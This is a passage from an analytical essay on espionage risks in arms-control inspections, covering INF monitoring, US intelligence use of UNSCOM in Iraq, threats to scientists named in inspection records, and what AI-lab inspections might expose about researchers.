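The dispute was therefore mostly about control of the X-ray machine. The Soviet Union had accepted the X-ray in principle when it signed the treaty, and it let the Americans scan its newest mobile missile once it found the rules for running the machine acceptable. This is close to Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control, though she was writing about newer technology.

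### Why the arrangement lasted

Each government expected the other to collect what intelligence it could, and the inspections continued anyway. One reason is that a government that expelled or harassed inspectors could expect the same treatment for its own. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Utah, and Englund and Connell sometimes flew to Magna to see for themselves.

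The rules also let each side deal with suspected spies without a public dispute. A host could reject a proposed inspector, deny an outing or search a suitcase without further comment.

The arrangement may have been acceptable mainly because the information that leaked probably did little military harm. An attacker who knew how many SS-25s left the factory still wouldn't know where they went, and the SS-25 travelled by road once it was in service. The plant's location was already public. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the inspections gave the United States a lot of assurance about the SS-20 while only slightly increasing what it could do in a war. The Soviet government gave away more at Votkinsk than the United States did at Magna, but in return it got rid of American missiles that could hit targets in the western Soviet Union.

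Ritter and Lifflander give more credit to the people at the gate. Officers who had spent two years solving problems together knew whom to talk to in March 1990. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports at least half a dozen marriages from Votkinsk. Good relations probably helped end the dispute quickly. But former inspectors have a natural reason to think so, and the missiles began moving through CargoScan only after both capitals had sent delegations.

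The monitoring also took place in unusually favourable years. Relations were improving when the teams arrived, and the Soviet Union dissolved within four years. Neither side had to decide whether to keep the other's intelligence-trained officers at its factory gate while expecting a war. In the calmer years that followed, START extended the American mission at Votkinsk beyond its original 13 years.

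## UN weapons inspectors in Iraq and US intelligence

The inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna had some protection because each government could retaliate if the other mistreated its people or abused its access. Iraq admitted inspectors in the 1990s because it had lost the Gulf War. It had no inspectors of its own to send to the countries inspecting it, so it could not retaliate in the same way.

In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and dismantle everything except the nuclear programme, which it left to the IAEA. The Council made the end of economic sanctions depend on Iraq's cooperation.

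### Why UNSCOM relied on other governments

Saddam Hussein destroyed most of his undeclared weapons in secret in 1991, along with the records that could have proved it. His officials then admitted only what they thought the inspectors already knew, according to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter based on Iraqi records that coalition forces captured in 2003. Inspectors therefore got little from questioning officials unless someone had already given them the information.

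UNSCOM had no satellites, spy planes or agents. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who ran it until July 1997, writes in the Carnegie Endowment's *Iraq* (2002) that more than 30 governments gave it intelligence, though fewer than five did so regularly. The United States flew U-2 spy planes over Iraq for UNSCOM. The planes carried UN insignia, and Baghdad received 24 hours' notice of flights. The photographs belonged to UNSCOM, but it needed American approval to share them with other governments. UNSCOM had only two photo interpreters, so Israeli specialists helped.

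This help came from governments that had bombed Iraq. Israel had destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor complex in 1981, although the reactors were under IAEA safeguards. Some scholars argue that Iraq therefore saw a demand to list its former weapons sites as a demand for a list of targets. UNSCOM's files became very detailed, and by the late 1990s its monitoring cameras covered more than 300 arms installations and research facilities.

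The addresses probably gave the United States little information that it couldn't get from photographs. Information about what went on in each building was more useful, as was a record of the equipment that inspectors had already destroyed, which would let an attacker skip the plants that no longer mattered. Iraq had more reason than the Soviet Union to fear such a list because it couldn't strike back at the countries likely to use one. But the same files could also protect a plant by showing that nothing worth bombing was left there.

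Governments also lent UNSCOM many of its experts, some of them from intelligence services. TIME reported in January 1999 that Russia had sent a senior KGB officer. Ekeus said that in 1991 he had found American team leaders reporting directly to Washington and had stopped it.

### Three listening operations

In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. He told the CIA that the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization, which protected Saddam, also ran the concealment of his weapons. UNSCOM began to investigate the concealment itself and decided to listen to the radio traffic of the people running it.

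Reporters later uncovered three eavesdropping operations connected with UNSCOM. They overlapped in time, and accounts of the affair often run them together.

| | Inspectors' scanners | Automated device | Antennas in the camera relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1996–97 | From March 1998 | From 1996; abandoned before December 1998 |
| Signals | Coded radio traffic of Saddam's security forces | The same traffic, on frequencies the United States chose | Microwave links between army commanders and their units |
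| Who ran it | UNSCOM, with Israeli, British and American help | The United States, with UNSCOM's agreement | The United States |
| Who knew at the top of UNSCOM | Its chairman | Its chairman and his American deputy | Reportedly only the American deputy |
| Who received the product | Analysts in Israel, Britain and the United States, who reported to UNSCOM | The United States, which passed on part of it | The United States |
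| Evidence | US officials confirmed it | US officials confirmed it | Unnamed sources and classified documents; officials would not confirm or deny it |

The scanners were the idea of Scott Ritter, the former counterintelligence officer at Votkinsk, who had become an UNSCOM inspector. In 1995 he asked Israel for commercial scanners and recorders, and Ekeus approved their use the next year (Lippman and Gellman 1999, *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*). Inspectors carried the equipment in backpacks and recorded Iraqi units warning weapons sites that a team was on its way. The tapes had to be decoded abroad, so the inspectors never learned of a warning in time to catch anyone, but they did learn how the concealment worked. The work was slow, and TIME reported that 99% of the conversations the British deciphered were useless.

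The people hiding weapons were also Saddam's bodyguards, and they used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs, so UNSCOM could not monitor one without the other. In this operation, at least, UNSCOM had started the collection for its own purposes. Its chairman, Ekeus, said he told members of the Security Council in early 1997 that the search for weapons might produce information useful for tracking Saddam.

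That changed in March 1998. An American military intelligence operative entered Iraq as a member of an UNSCOM team and installed automated equipment inside ordinary-looking objects. The equipment recorded only the frequencies that interested the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service, and sent the recordings by satellite to the agency's headquarters. US officials explained the change by saying that Ekeus and his successor, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, had feared for inspectors' lives if Iraq found the backpacks. Ritter said Washington had pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw so that it could control the intelligence collected.

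Israeli codebreakers had given UNSCOM complete transcripts, but the NSA gave it only partial ones, which only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, could see. US officials told Lippman and Gellman that they passed on everything relevant to the search for weapons. They admitted keeping the rest, including material that might help to destabilise Saddam, though they said it had been of little use for that. UNSCOM could not check these claims. Some of its officials were suspicious enough that the Americans arranged for them to visit the NSA and look at the raw material, though they could inspect only what the agency showed them.

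The third operation, which Gellman (1999) described in the Washington Post on 2 March, had nothing to do with weapons inspection. At first, inspectors drove out to collect tapes from UNSCOM's cameras. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. According to Gellman's sources, the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in them and placed some of the relays near important junctions of the Iraqi army's microwave network. Microwave beams are narrow and run from hilltop to hilltop, so aircraft and satellites have trouble intercepting them.

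The antennas picked up Iraqi commanders talking to infantry and armoured units in the field. American planners valued this traffic, but it had no bearing on banned weapons. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in the "troop rotation policy" of an Iraqi army corps. American officials said they had not wanted to depend on a multinational body that might stop operating. They had considered the risk of discrediting international inspections and thought the operation was unlikely to be discovered. The sources said the CIA told Duelfer about it so that UNSCOM's staff would not interfere, but did not tell Ekeus or Butler.

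Ekeus didn't believe it. He said the relays stood in the open and that Iraqi technicians, who were always taking them apart, would have noticed anything that didn't belong. No official has publicly answered this serious objection. But Gellman had documents as well as sources, and he also reported that UNSCOM's own technical staff had detected unexplained bursts of transmission from the ground when U-2s passed overhead. An Iranian agent noticed encrypted transmissions too, and in May 1997 Britain, which had intercepted the agent's report, asked the NSA about them. These details support the claim that somebody was transmitting secretly from UNSCOM's premises, but they don't show where the antennas were.

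The American denials are not very convincing. Until 7 January 1999, officials denied using any intelligence connected with UNSCOM for American purposes. That day they admitted the first two operations, but insisted that everyone they had placed on UNSCOM worked only for UNSCOM. When Gellman interviewed spokesmen for the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA for his March report, they all declined to repeat a categorical denial.

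### What rests on Ritter alone

Ritter made the graver charge, in a book he was about to publish in 1999, that the CIA had put paramilitary officers on inspection teams. He wrote that nine CIA officials were on a team in Iraq in June 1996, during a failed coup against Saddam, and might have orchestrated it. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* relays this from the New York Times, which noted that he did not offer proof of all his claims.

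Ritter said he had organised some of the inspections with a senior CIA official, which would have put him in a position to know who was on the teams. He was also in a dispute with the US government, which had cut him off from the 1998 intercepts, partly because the Justice Department was investigating whether he had improperly given classified information to Israel. He resigned that August, accusing the Clinton administration of undermining the inspectors, and the White House in turn tried to discredit him.

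Gellman's report makes part of the charge more plausible, because it describes at least two employees of the CIA's clandestine service working under UNSCOM's name. But those two ran cameras, and their presence doesn't link UNSCOM to a coup. That distinction may have mattered little to Saddam. In the month of the coup attempt, UNSCOM was in a standoff with Iraq over access to Special Republican Guard bases, and anyone responsible for Saddam's safety would have had to consider that the standoff and the coup attempt might be connected.

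### Desert Fox

Iraq stopped cooperating with inspections in August 1998 and with monitoring in October. On 15 December, Butler reported that Iraq had not kept its promise to cooperate fully. The inspectors left, and on 16 December the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, a four-day bombing campaign. According to the Arms Control Association, the first strikes came while the Security Council was still discussing the report. Butler denied having written the report to suit Washington.

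William Cohen, the US defence secretary, gave as the aims of the operation to "degrade" Saddam's ability to make and use banned weapons, to reduce the threat to Iraq's neighbours and to show the price of defying the UN, according to Air University (2005). The targets suggest another aim too. The blog Musings on Iraq (2012) counts 49 strikes against elements of the government, including palaces, the headquarters of the ruling party and the offices of Abid Hamid Mahmoud, Saddam's chief of staff. One of the main targets on the first night was Saddam's sleeping quarters outside Baghdad, as Arkin (1999), in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose*, reported. The Boston Globe named Mahmoud as head of Saddam's personal security and said that a bomb or missile had destroyed his home. (That report comes here by way of the World Socialist Web Site (1999), which was strongly hostile to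 the operation.)

Newspapers claimed that the UNSCOM intercepts had helped Washington choose its bombing targets, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Officials partly conceded this to TIME, saying the devices had recorded information that could be used to follow Saddam's security team and that provided details on possible bombing targets. One senior intelligence official said the information had helped "only moderately" because the United States had so many other sources on Iraq.

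The list of targets doesn't show how much the intercepts contributed. Palaces and ministries are large buildings that could be found without a hidden receiver. Intercepts would have been most useful for learning which offices and houses Saddam's protectors were using that month, and the automated device had been running since March. A strike on the Special Republican Guard also doesn't prove that Washington was misusing UNSCOM's access. If the Guard was hiding weapons, as UNSCOM believed, attacking it fit both Cohen's stated aims and an attempt to kill Saddam or bring down his government. The case that UNSCOM's access helped with the targeting therefore rests mainly on what the officials told TIME.

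### Why Saddam blocked the inspectors

After the 2003 invasion showed that Iraq had no banned weapons, scholars had to explain why Saddam had obstructed inspections that could have cleared him. The political scientist Gregory Koblentz argues that Saddam was protecting himself, and Coe and Vaynman build their account of Iraq on Koblentz's work. In captured recordings, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime's internal security. Inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where Saddam lived because they were big enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Organization, which guarded him, because it also hid weapons. Nearly every visit that Iraq obstructed involved sites tied to Saddam's security.

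Saddam Hussein's fear was reasonable, since the United States was trying to overthrow him during these years and he survived several plots. Some American intelligence analysts suggested at the time that he might be worried about his own security, but senior officials took his refusals as evidence that he had weapons.

The best-known rival explanation is that Saddam wanted enemies such as Iran to believe that he might still have banned weapons. *Beware of Dog*, an article in a student journal, compares his statements to FBI interrogators with the inspectors' reports and finds this feasible. But he was also trying to get sanctions lifted, so he would have had to persuade the Security Council that he had no such weapons while keeping Iran in doubt. *Sanctions with Inspectors* examines the Iraqi records and finds no new evidence for this theory.

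A third explanation in the chapter is that Iraqi leaders came to think nothing they revealed would end the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers more than once that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. American policy gave him grounds for this view. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on banned weapons. In October 1998 Congress made it US policy to seek Saddam's removal.

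The records fit different explanations at different times. In September 1991 Iraqi officials kept inspectors in a car park to stop them leaving with documents about the nuclear weapons programme. Iraq was hiding what it had done, and nobody's personal safety was at stake. After Kamel defected, Iraq led inspectors to a large store of documents at his chicken farm. The CIA later concluded that this was a real attempt to come clean and that major concealment had ended in 1995. At that point UNSCOM started to investigate the concealment and asked for more access to the palaces and security units. Koblentz's explanation is strongest from then on, and *Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts concern about the regime's survival as part of the explanation, especially after 1998.

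If the CIA's later conclusion is right, some of the traffic the inspectors picked up on their scanners may not have concerned banned weapons. A guard who hurried to move a file on hearing that foreigners were coming could have been hiding a weapons record or the president's travel plans. After four years of being lied to, the inspectors had good reason to suspect a weapons record.

The third explanation also exposes a gap in Coe and Vaynman's account. They argue that Saddam would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections if they had not endangered his security. In their own model, however, a state complies because it receives something in return. If the United States meant to keep the sanctions whatever inspectors found, Saddam had little to gain by complying, and even a small risk to his safety would have been enough to make him refuse. Fear for his safety and despair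 over sanctions probably reinforced each other, since a government that says it wants a leader gone is both likely to misuse inspections and unlikely to reward him for accepting them.

Ekeus tried to resolve the security problem through an agreement with Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister. In June 1996 they agreed that UNSCOM could enter any site and would respect Iraq's "legitimate" security concerns, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. Iraqi obstruction continued. The agreement covered inspectors' conduct when entering sites but not the hidden antennas, which, if Gellman's sources are right, were already in relays that the Iraqi government had accepted without agreeing to the antennas.

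### The end of UNSCOM

On 6 January 1999 the Washington Post, citing unnamed confidants, reported that the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, was convinced that Washington had used UNSCOM to penetrate Saddam's security apparatus. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?*, Annan's office said he had no knowledge of it. Clinton administration officials suspected his staff of leaking the story to get rid of Butler, whose confrontational approach Annan disliked. In March Annan said only that he would have preferred everyone working for the UN to concentrate on disarmament.

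Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for the United States. Associates told Gellman that Butler had said privately that if the March story was true, he and Ekeus had "been played for suckers". Butler had announced in February that he would not seek another term.

Iraq had halted the inspections before any reports about the intercepts appeared, and the Council had been divided over Iraq for years, so the scandal did not end the inspections by itself. The Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999) attributes UNSCOM's end to Desert Fox. In the Carnegie Endowment's collection, Joseph Cirincione gives more weight to UNSCOM's closeness to Washington and the reports of espionage, which he thinks lost it the Council's support. Both probably mattered, at different points. The bombing gave Iraq a reason to keep the inspectors out, and the spying made it harder to argue that UNSCOM should go back.

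A panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim reviewed the system that spring. It found that most of Iraq's banned programmes were gone but that important gaps remained, especially on biological weapons. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that the panel wanted monitoring to be, if anything, more intrusive than before, and to serve only the Council's resolutions. The panel also wanted inspectors to be UN employees wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. Governments find it harder to give orders to people whose salaries and careers they don't control, although a UN employee can still be a spy.

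In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Russia, China and France abstained. Iraq immediately rejected the new body and kept inspectors out for almost three more years. Cirincione thought those three governments would resist any return to a body like UNSCOM or any weakening of UNMOVIC's UN character.

Annan, Butler and Ekeus all worried that the affair would damage verification elsewhere. James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, answered that Iraq was a unique case because other arms control is voluntary. This fairly describes how the inspections started, but it doesn't reassure a government deciding whether to let inspectors install a radio relay. In 2025, Iranian officials accused the IAEA of passing secrets to Israel and the United States. They had much weaker evidence than there is about UNSCOM,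 but a documented precedent makes such charges easier to believe.

### Whether inspectors could have managed without spies

Defenders of UNSCOM's methods say that inspections without intelligence would have failed. Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme from the IAEA before 1991, lied to UNSCOM for years and bugged the inspectors' rooms. One White House aide told TIME that UNSCOM's whole purpose was to spy on Iraq.

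Kamel's defection revealed that Iraq had loaded biological agents into missile warheads, which it had denied a month earlier. Ekeus considered U-2 photographs followed by quick site visits a uniquely effective tool. UNSCOM also discovered covert dealings between Iraq and more than 500 companies in over 40 countries. To do this, it needed help from governments, which insisted on secrecy even from their allies.

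The scanners are a weaker example because they never led inspectors to a hidden weapon in time, though they helped explain how Iraq was deceiving them. The defence doesn't cover the antennas in the relays at all, because UNSCOM neither requested nor received the traffic they intercepted.

Jessica Mathews, the Carnegie Endowment's president, argued in 2002 that reformers could not prevent a repetition by having governments give intelligence to inspectors and get nothing back. She said intelligence agencies won't keep supplying information unless they hear how accurate it was, so she listed two-way sharing among the critical requirements for UNMOVIC. Ekeus agreed, and proposed that an intelligence professional whom the main contributors trusted manage the exchange, with each conversation kept secret from other governments.

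This would probably have produced better inspections, but it leaves the host exposed, because an agency that hears inspectors found nothing in a building it named has learned something about that building. Iraq would have been kept out of the conversation and would have had to trust that the feedback concerned only weapons. Mathews wrote that Washington would have to resist the temptation to use the access for unrelated purposes, and warned that nothing would divide the Council more quickly than giving in to it. But she proposed no way for Iraq or the Council to check whether Washington had resisted.

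In 1999 Ekeus thought the story of the antennas could not be true. But in 2002 he wrote that supporting governments had made "clumsy efforts" to use UNSCOM's listening arrangements for other purposes. He did not say which governments or arrangements he meant, but he added that the efforts had harmed UNSCOM's credibility and gained the perpetrator nothing of value.

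## Scientists identified through inspection records

The UN inspectors in Iraq tried to identify scientists as well as find weapons. A government can empty a factory or burn its files before inspectors arrive, but the scientists still remember the work. An intelligence service may use the same names to try to recruit the scientists or put pressure on their families. Governments can also freeze the scientists' money and stop them travelling, and an enemy can kill them.

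### How names enter the record

Inspectors get some scientists' names from the host, which may have to supply a staff list, and others from documents they find. An organisation chart shows who is in charge of whom, and a signature on a purchase order links a person to a piece of equipment. A request for an interview also reveals, to anyone who hears of it, that inspectors think the person matters. Inspectors may later publish names in a report, and governments may put them on a sanctions list, which is public so that banks and border officials can act on it.

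The documents that Iraqi officials tried to keep from inspectors in the Baghdad car park in September 1991 identified the senior personnel running the secret nuclear weapons programme, according to David Kay, who led the team (Los Angeles Times, 1991). While the Iraqis held them there, the inspectors reported their findings by satellite telephone to the US State Department, and the UN later apologised for these reports (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Iraq had no way of knowing whether the findings included names.

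Within weeks, The Christian Science Monitor's *Iraqi Files Seized By UN Inspectors Seen As Possible 'Hit Lists'* reported fears that someone would use the files to choose whom to kill. Such killings had happened before. The Egyptian-born physicist in charge of Iraq's nuclear project was murdered in Paris in June 1980, and a former Mossad agent claims that Mossad was responsible. In 1990 an assassin killed Gerald Bull, who was designing an enormous gun for Iraq. Bull's son blamed an Israeli agent.

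Both men died before any UN inspector reached Iraq, so their killers found them some other way. But both spent time in Europe, and Bull was well known. The seized files would have been more useful for finding scientists who never travelled or published.

### Iraq's list of 500 names

Security Council Resolution 1441, passed in November 2002, gave inspectors the right to interview anyone they chose, without Iraqi officials present and outside Iraq if they wished, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002). On 12 December Hans Blix, who ran UNMOVIC, asked Iraq for the names of people associated with its weapons programmes. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that his spokesman said the list should run from the top down to scientists and engineers. It also reported that the full list might contain thousands of names, including about 100 people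 who the United States believed knew Saddam's secrets. Diplomats thought that if Iraq refused to name its experts, it could give Washington its final justification for war.

Iraq handed over the names of more than 500 scientists on 28 December, according to the IAEA (2002). A short list would have looked like concealment, and inspectors could have compared it with the names they already had from the 1990s, but a hostile government could learn from a complete list whom to approach. UN staff translated the list from Arabic in Baghdad, and CBS News' *Iraq Gives UN List Of Scientists* mentions copies, so Iraq could not control who read it.

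The inspectors also sometimes disclosed names. On 24 December, an IAEA spokesman said the agency was interviewing Iraqi scientists but would not reveal "when or how many or with whom" (IAEA, 2002). Four days later, the press statement that announced the list also named a metallurgist whom the agency had just interviewed.

Sabah Abdel-Nour, the first scientist inspectors asked to see alone, insisted on having Iraqi officials present, according to the Lawrence Journal-World. Dawn's *UN starts questioning Iraqi scientists* quotes his account. He had worked on the old nuclear programme, and the IAEA had interviewed him before 1998. This time he asked for a representative of the Iraqi directorate that dealt with the inspectors, and one sat through the meeting, which lasted more than an hour.

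An Iraqi scientist who refused to see inspectors alone may well have been afraid to talk, but that did not mean he had anything to reveal. A scientist interviewed alone had no witness to what he said. If inspectors turned up at a hidden site the next week, Saddam's security services could suspect him, whereas an official in the room could confirm that he had given nothing away. Scientists had the same reason to refuse whether or not they had secrets, so inspectors could learn very little from a refusal.

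Interviews abroad were supposed to remove that fear. The Bush administration pressed for them, and Time's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* reported that UNMOVIC planned to invite scientists to Cyprus. The resolution allowed inspectors to take the scientists' families too, but gave no guidance on how to get anyone out or where to hold the interviews. David Albright, a former inspector, told BBC News that people with credible information would need asylum.

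Iraq no longer had any banned weapons, so most of the scientists on the list probably had little information to trade for asylum abroad. A scientist who had stopped weapons work in 1991, and said so in Cyprus, might have had to go home and explain to the security services what he had discussed. Even a family that won asylum would have left parents, brothers and sisters behind.

### The killings in Iran

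At least four people connected with Iran's nuclear programme died in attacks between 2010 and early 2012. Iran blamed Israel, the United States and the IAEA, although its account of what the agency had done kept changing.

After a bomb killed the nuclear scientist Majid Shahriari in November 2010, Iran's intelligence minister said that spies were working among the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Asharq Al-Awsat. In October 2011 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad claimed that the IAEA had given scientists' names to Israel, according to Radio Zamaneh's *Ahmadinejad accuses IAEA of releasing list of Iranian scientists*. The next month the IAEA published a report on Iran's suspected weapons work, and Iran's envoy, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, complained that it had made scientists targets by naming them (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011, *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists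 Human Targets, Says Iran*). On 11 January 2012 a man on a motorcycle killed Mostafa Ahmadi-Roshan, who worked at the Natanz enrichment plant. Iran suggested to the Security Council that the killers had used the Council's sanctions list and the IAEA's interviews with scientists, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran says scientist's killer may have used UN info*.

The report can't explain the earlier deaths, because it came out on 8 November 2011 and only Ahmadi-Roshan died after that. According to The Jewish Chronicle, Western media had much of the report before its release. This gave Iran some grounds to complain about confidentiality, though the leak may have come from a member government.

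Iran told the Council that Ahmadi-Roshan had recently met inspectors. The agency replied that it did not know him and had never talked to him, MintPress News reported. Inspectors visited Natanz regularly, so he could have met one without giving an interview. But the attacker stuck a magnetic bomb to his car during the morning rush hour, which required knowing his car, his route and when he left home. An inspector would have had no reason to record these details. People who could learn them in Tehran could probably also learn who worked at Natanz.

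The sanctions list is a more plausible source than a leak because it was public. But governments propose the names on such lists. If Israel or the United States organised the killings, as Iran believes, they probably learned little from the list that they or their allies hadn't supplied. At most, it confirmed what their analysts suspected. The list would have been more useful to a group without an intelligence service.

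In 2018 Israel seized an archive of Iran's nuclear records. The archive came too late to help with the killings of 2010–2012 but could have helped with later ones, since a programme's own papers are likely to show who did what in more detail than an inspector's notes. In 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's weapons research. His name had been public for years, so his killers did not need the archive or a leak to identify him.

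Israel killed far more scientists in June 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts eleven whom the Israeli military named, and almost 20 including those identified by the media. Many of their relatives also died, which suggests that Israel hit some of the scientists at home. Inspection records might have supplied some of the names, but probably not the addresses.

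Iran published its most specific accusation three days before that war. TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran* reports that the Iranian news agency Fars, citing an unnamed intelligence source, said secret Israeli documents showed the IAEA passing Iran's confidential letters to Israel. The IAEA had also allegedly disclosed the names of scientists who were later assassinated. Such documents, if genuine, would be much better evidence than anything Iran had offered before, but the claim comes from Iranian intelligence.

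After the war, Iran said that its agents had obtained the identities of 189 Israeli nuclear and military experts. Ynet's *Iran publishes alleged leak of Israeli nuclear sites, experts and secret files* notes that nobody could verify this independently. If the claim is true, Iran identified its enemy's scientists by spying, without inspections, and Israel could have done the same in Iran.

The agency's director general once demanded evidence that the agency had played a role in the killings. Iran sent him a Fars book about them, according to The Tower.

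None of this shows that inspection records led the killers to anyone. Iran's complaint about the 2011 report is stronger because it doesn't depend on a leak. The agency could have asked Iran privately for interviews and described the suspected work without naming the people doing it. Publishing the names let other governments check the agency's claims against their own information, but the agency could have given them the names in confidence.

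The killings also made it harder for the agency to interview anyone. Later in January 2012 an IAEA team flew to Tehran hoping to question scientists suspected of weapons work. MintPress News reported that a dozen hard-liners were waiting at the airport with photographs of Ahmadi-Roshan. Iran might refuse such interviews to hide what its scientists knew, but after four deaths outsiders could not easily dismiss the possibility that it was protecting them.

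### A visitor who changed sides

Inspectors can also become targets, because a delegation has to include people who understand the subject, and a foreign intelligence service may want to talk to them.

In December 1991 a Soviet team visited four American sites to look for biological weapons, after American and British experts had visited Soviet laboratories that January. One of the 13 visitors was Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, the second in command of Biopreparat, which developed germ weapons under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical agency. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes how he persuaded his chief to put him on the team by reminding him that he had hosted the Western experts. Alibek also thought he was well qualified to spot a hidden programme because he had directed the concealment of the Soviet one.

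The team included scientists, army officers, diplomats and spies. A colonel from military intelligence told the others to say that he worked for the Ministry of Health. Before they left, an intelligence officer showed them satellite pictures of suspicious buildings. One of these, at the army's Fort Detrick in Maryland, contained road salt, which the head of the military group confirmed by tasting it. In Arkansas another officer stopped the bus and climbed a water tower. Alibek concluded that the United States had no germ weapons programme.

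On the last afternoon the visitors asked Lisa Bronson, the Pentagon official escorting them, what scientists earned in America. She said that a government scientist made between $50,000 and $70,000 a year, and one in private industry as much as $200,000. At the time a leading Russian scientist made about $100 a month. Alibek asked whether someone with his experience could find a job. "If you know English," she said. Everyone laughed when he told her he would ask for her help if he ever came back, and he took her business card home with him.

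In a summary attached to the team's report, Biopreparat's chief claimed that the visit proved there was an American weapons programme. Early in 1992 Alibek resigned from the army and then from Biopreparat, and went to work for a Kazakh bank. He believed the security services were tapping his telephone, and he turned down an offer to run a germ weapons organisation for Kazakhstan. He then asked a businesswoman who lived in New York to ring the number on Bronson's card.

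When he visited New York that September, the Americans wanted him to stay, in case Moscow never let him out again, and offered to bring his family later. He refused, went home and soon left with his wife and three children. For most of the next year he answered questions in an office near Washington. He said the Soviet programme had employed at least 30,000 scientists at dozens of sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* (2007).

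The United States hosted the December 1991 visit but got far more intelligence from it than the Soviet inspectors did. It is less clear whether the United States recruited Alibek. By his account, nobody asked him to do anything during the visit, and he left mostly because of how the authorities treated him in Moscow and Kazakhstan. The visit changed his mind about American weapons and gave him someone to call. However, his memoir is the main source, and he writes that the details of his escape are the only secrets he has resolved to keep, so outsiders can't tell how much American officials did to bring him over.

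According to course slides from the University of Maryland (2019), Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Biopreparat institute, defected in October 1989. That was more than a year before the American and British visit, so defection didn't require an inspection.

Alibek's family mattered more to the KGB than his contacts abroad. A friend who worked there told him that some people were nervous about him. The friend said he had been reassuring them that Alibek would never live abroad without his wife and children and would never get permission to take them.

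### What inspection records would add about AI researchers

China now also restricts the families of some of its AI experts. In early 2025 it told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*. The authorities feared that travellers would reveal secrets or that Washington would detain them as bargaining chips. Those who did go had to report in detail on whom they had met.

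By May 2026 some experts at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In September new rules allowed exit bans on people thought to endanger industrial or technological security, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Later that month Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and it was unclear whether the rule covered the families of everyone already restricted.

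Bloomberg doesn't give Beijing's reason for including families, but there is evidence that families influence where researchers live. *中美AI競賽｜人才「保衛戰」燒向家人？*, an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01, reports that Microsoft offered 1,000 of its top engineers in China a move abroad in 2024, and only about a third accepted. Many senior engineers left Microsoft for Chinese universities and firms, partly to stay near relatives. The article also cites Carnegie Endowment figures for 2025, when the United States gained a net 2,145 top AI researchers and China lost 1,729.

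No agreement lets foreign inspectors into Chinese AI laboratories, so inspections didn't prompt these restrictions. But a government that wants to know whom its researchers met on a trip to California would probably resist letting foreigners interview them in private.

AI researchers usually publish under their own names, so a rival already knows who most of them are. It would learn more from inspection records about people who no longer publish. A staff roster would show who had joined a secret project. Logs of who opened a model's weights, and when, would identify people the rival could bribe or blackmail to get the weights. Interviews might reveal which engineer the others rely on when a training run fails, which a list of authors doesn't show.

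Some of this information would also be needed to check compliance. If a laboratory agreed to close a banned 40-person project, inspectors would want to know where those people went. If 35 of them turned up together at a new subsidiary, the project might have moved with them. Inspectors would need names, or some substitute for names, to check this.

Between the United States and China, I expect the main dangers to scientists to be job offers, blackmail and arrests. Killing scientists would be much riskier for either government than it was for Israel, because both have nuclear weapons and scientists of their own to lose. According to The Straits Times, Chinese officials choose whom to restrict based on how important each person is to the country, not just on rank or employer. A foreign intelligence service would want China's list of these people because it would show which researchers Beijing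 considers hardest to replace.

Researchers would also have to worry about the government of the country where they work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Chinese engineers in the United States who said that customs officers had confiscated and searched their devices or those of people they knew. Prosecutors brought high-profile cases against Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. If Chinese inspectors asked to speak privately to a Chinese-born engineer at an American laboratory, both governments might take an interest in what she said, and she might, like Abdel-Nour, prefer to have an official in the room.

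## Spying on the inspectors

Inspectors have secrets. Before a visit, they know which buildings they suspect and when they plan to arrive. Afterwards, they know what the host showed them, and they may hold tips from other governments. The host wants to learn what they suspect and where they will go next so it can prepare. Other states want the information the inspectorate has gathered from everyone it inspects.

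### How Iraq watched UNSCOM

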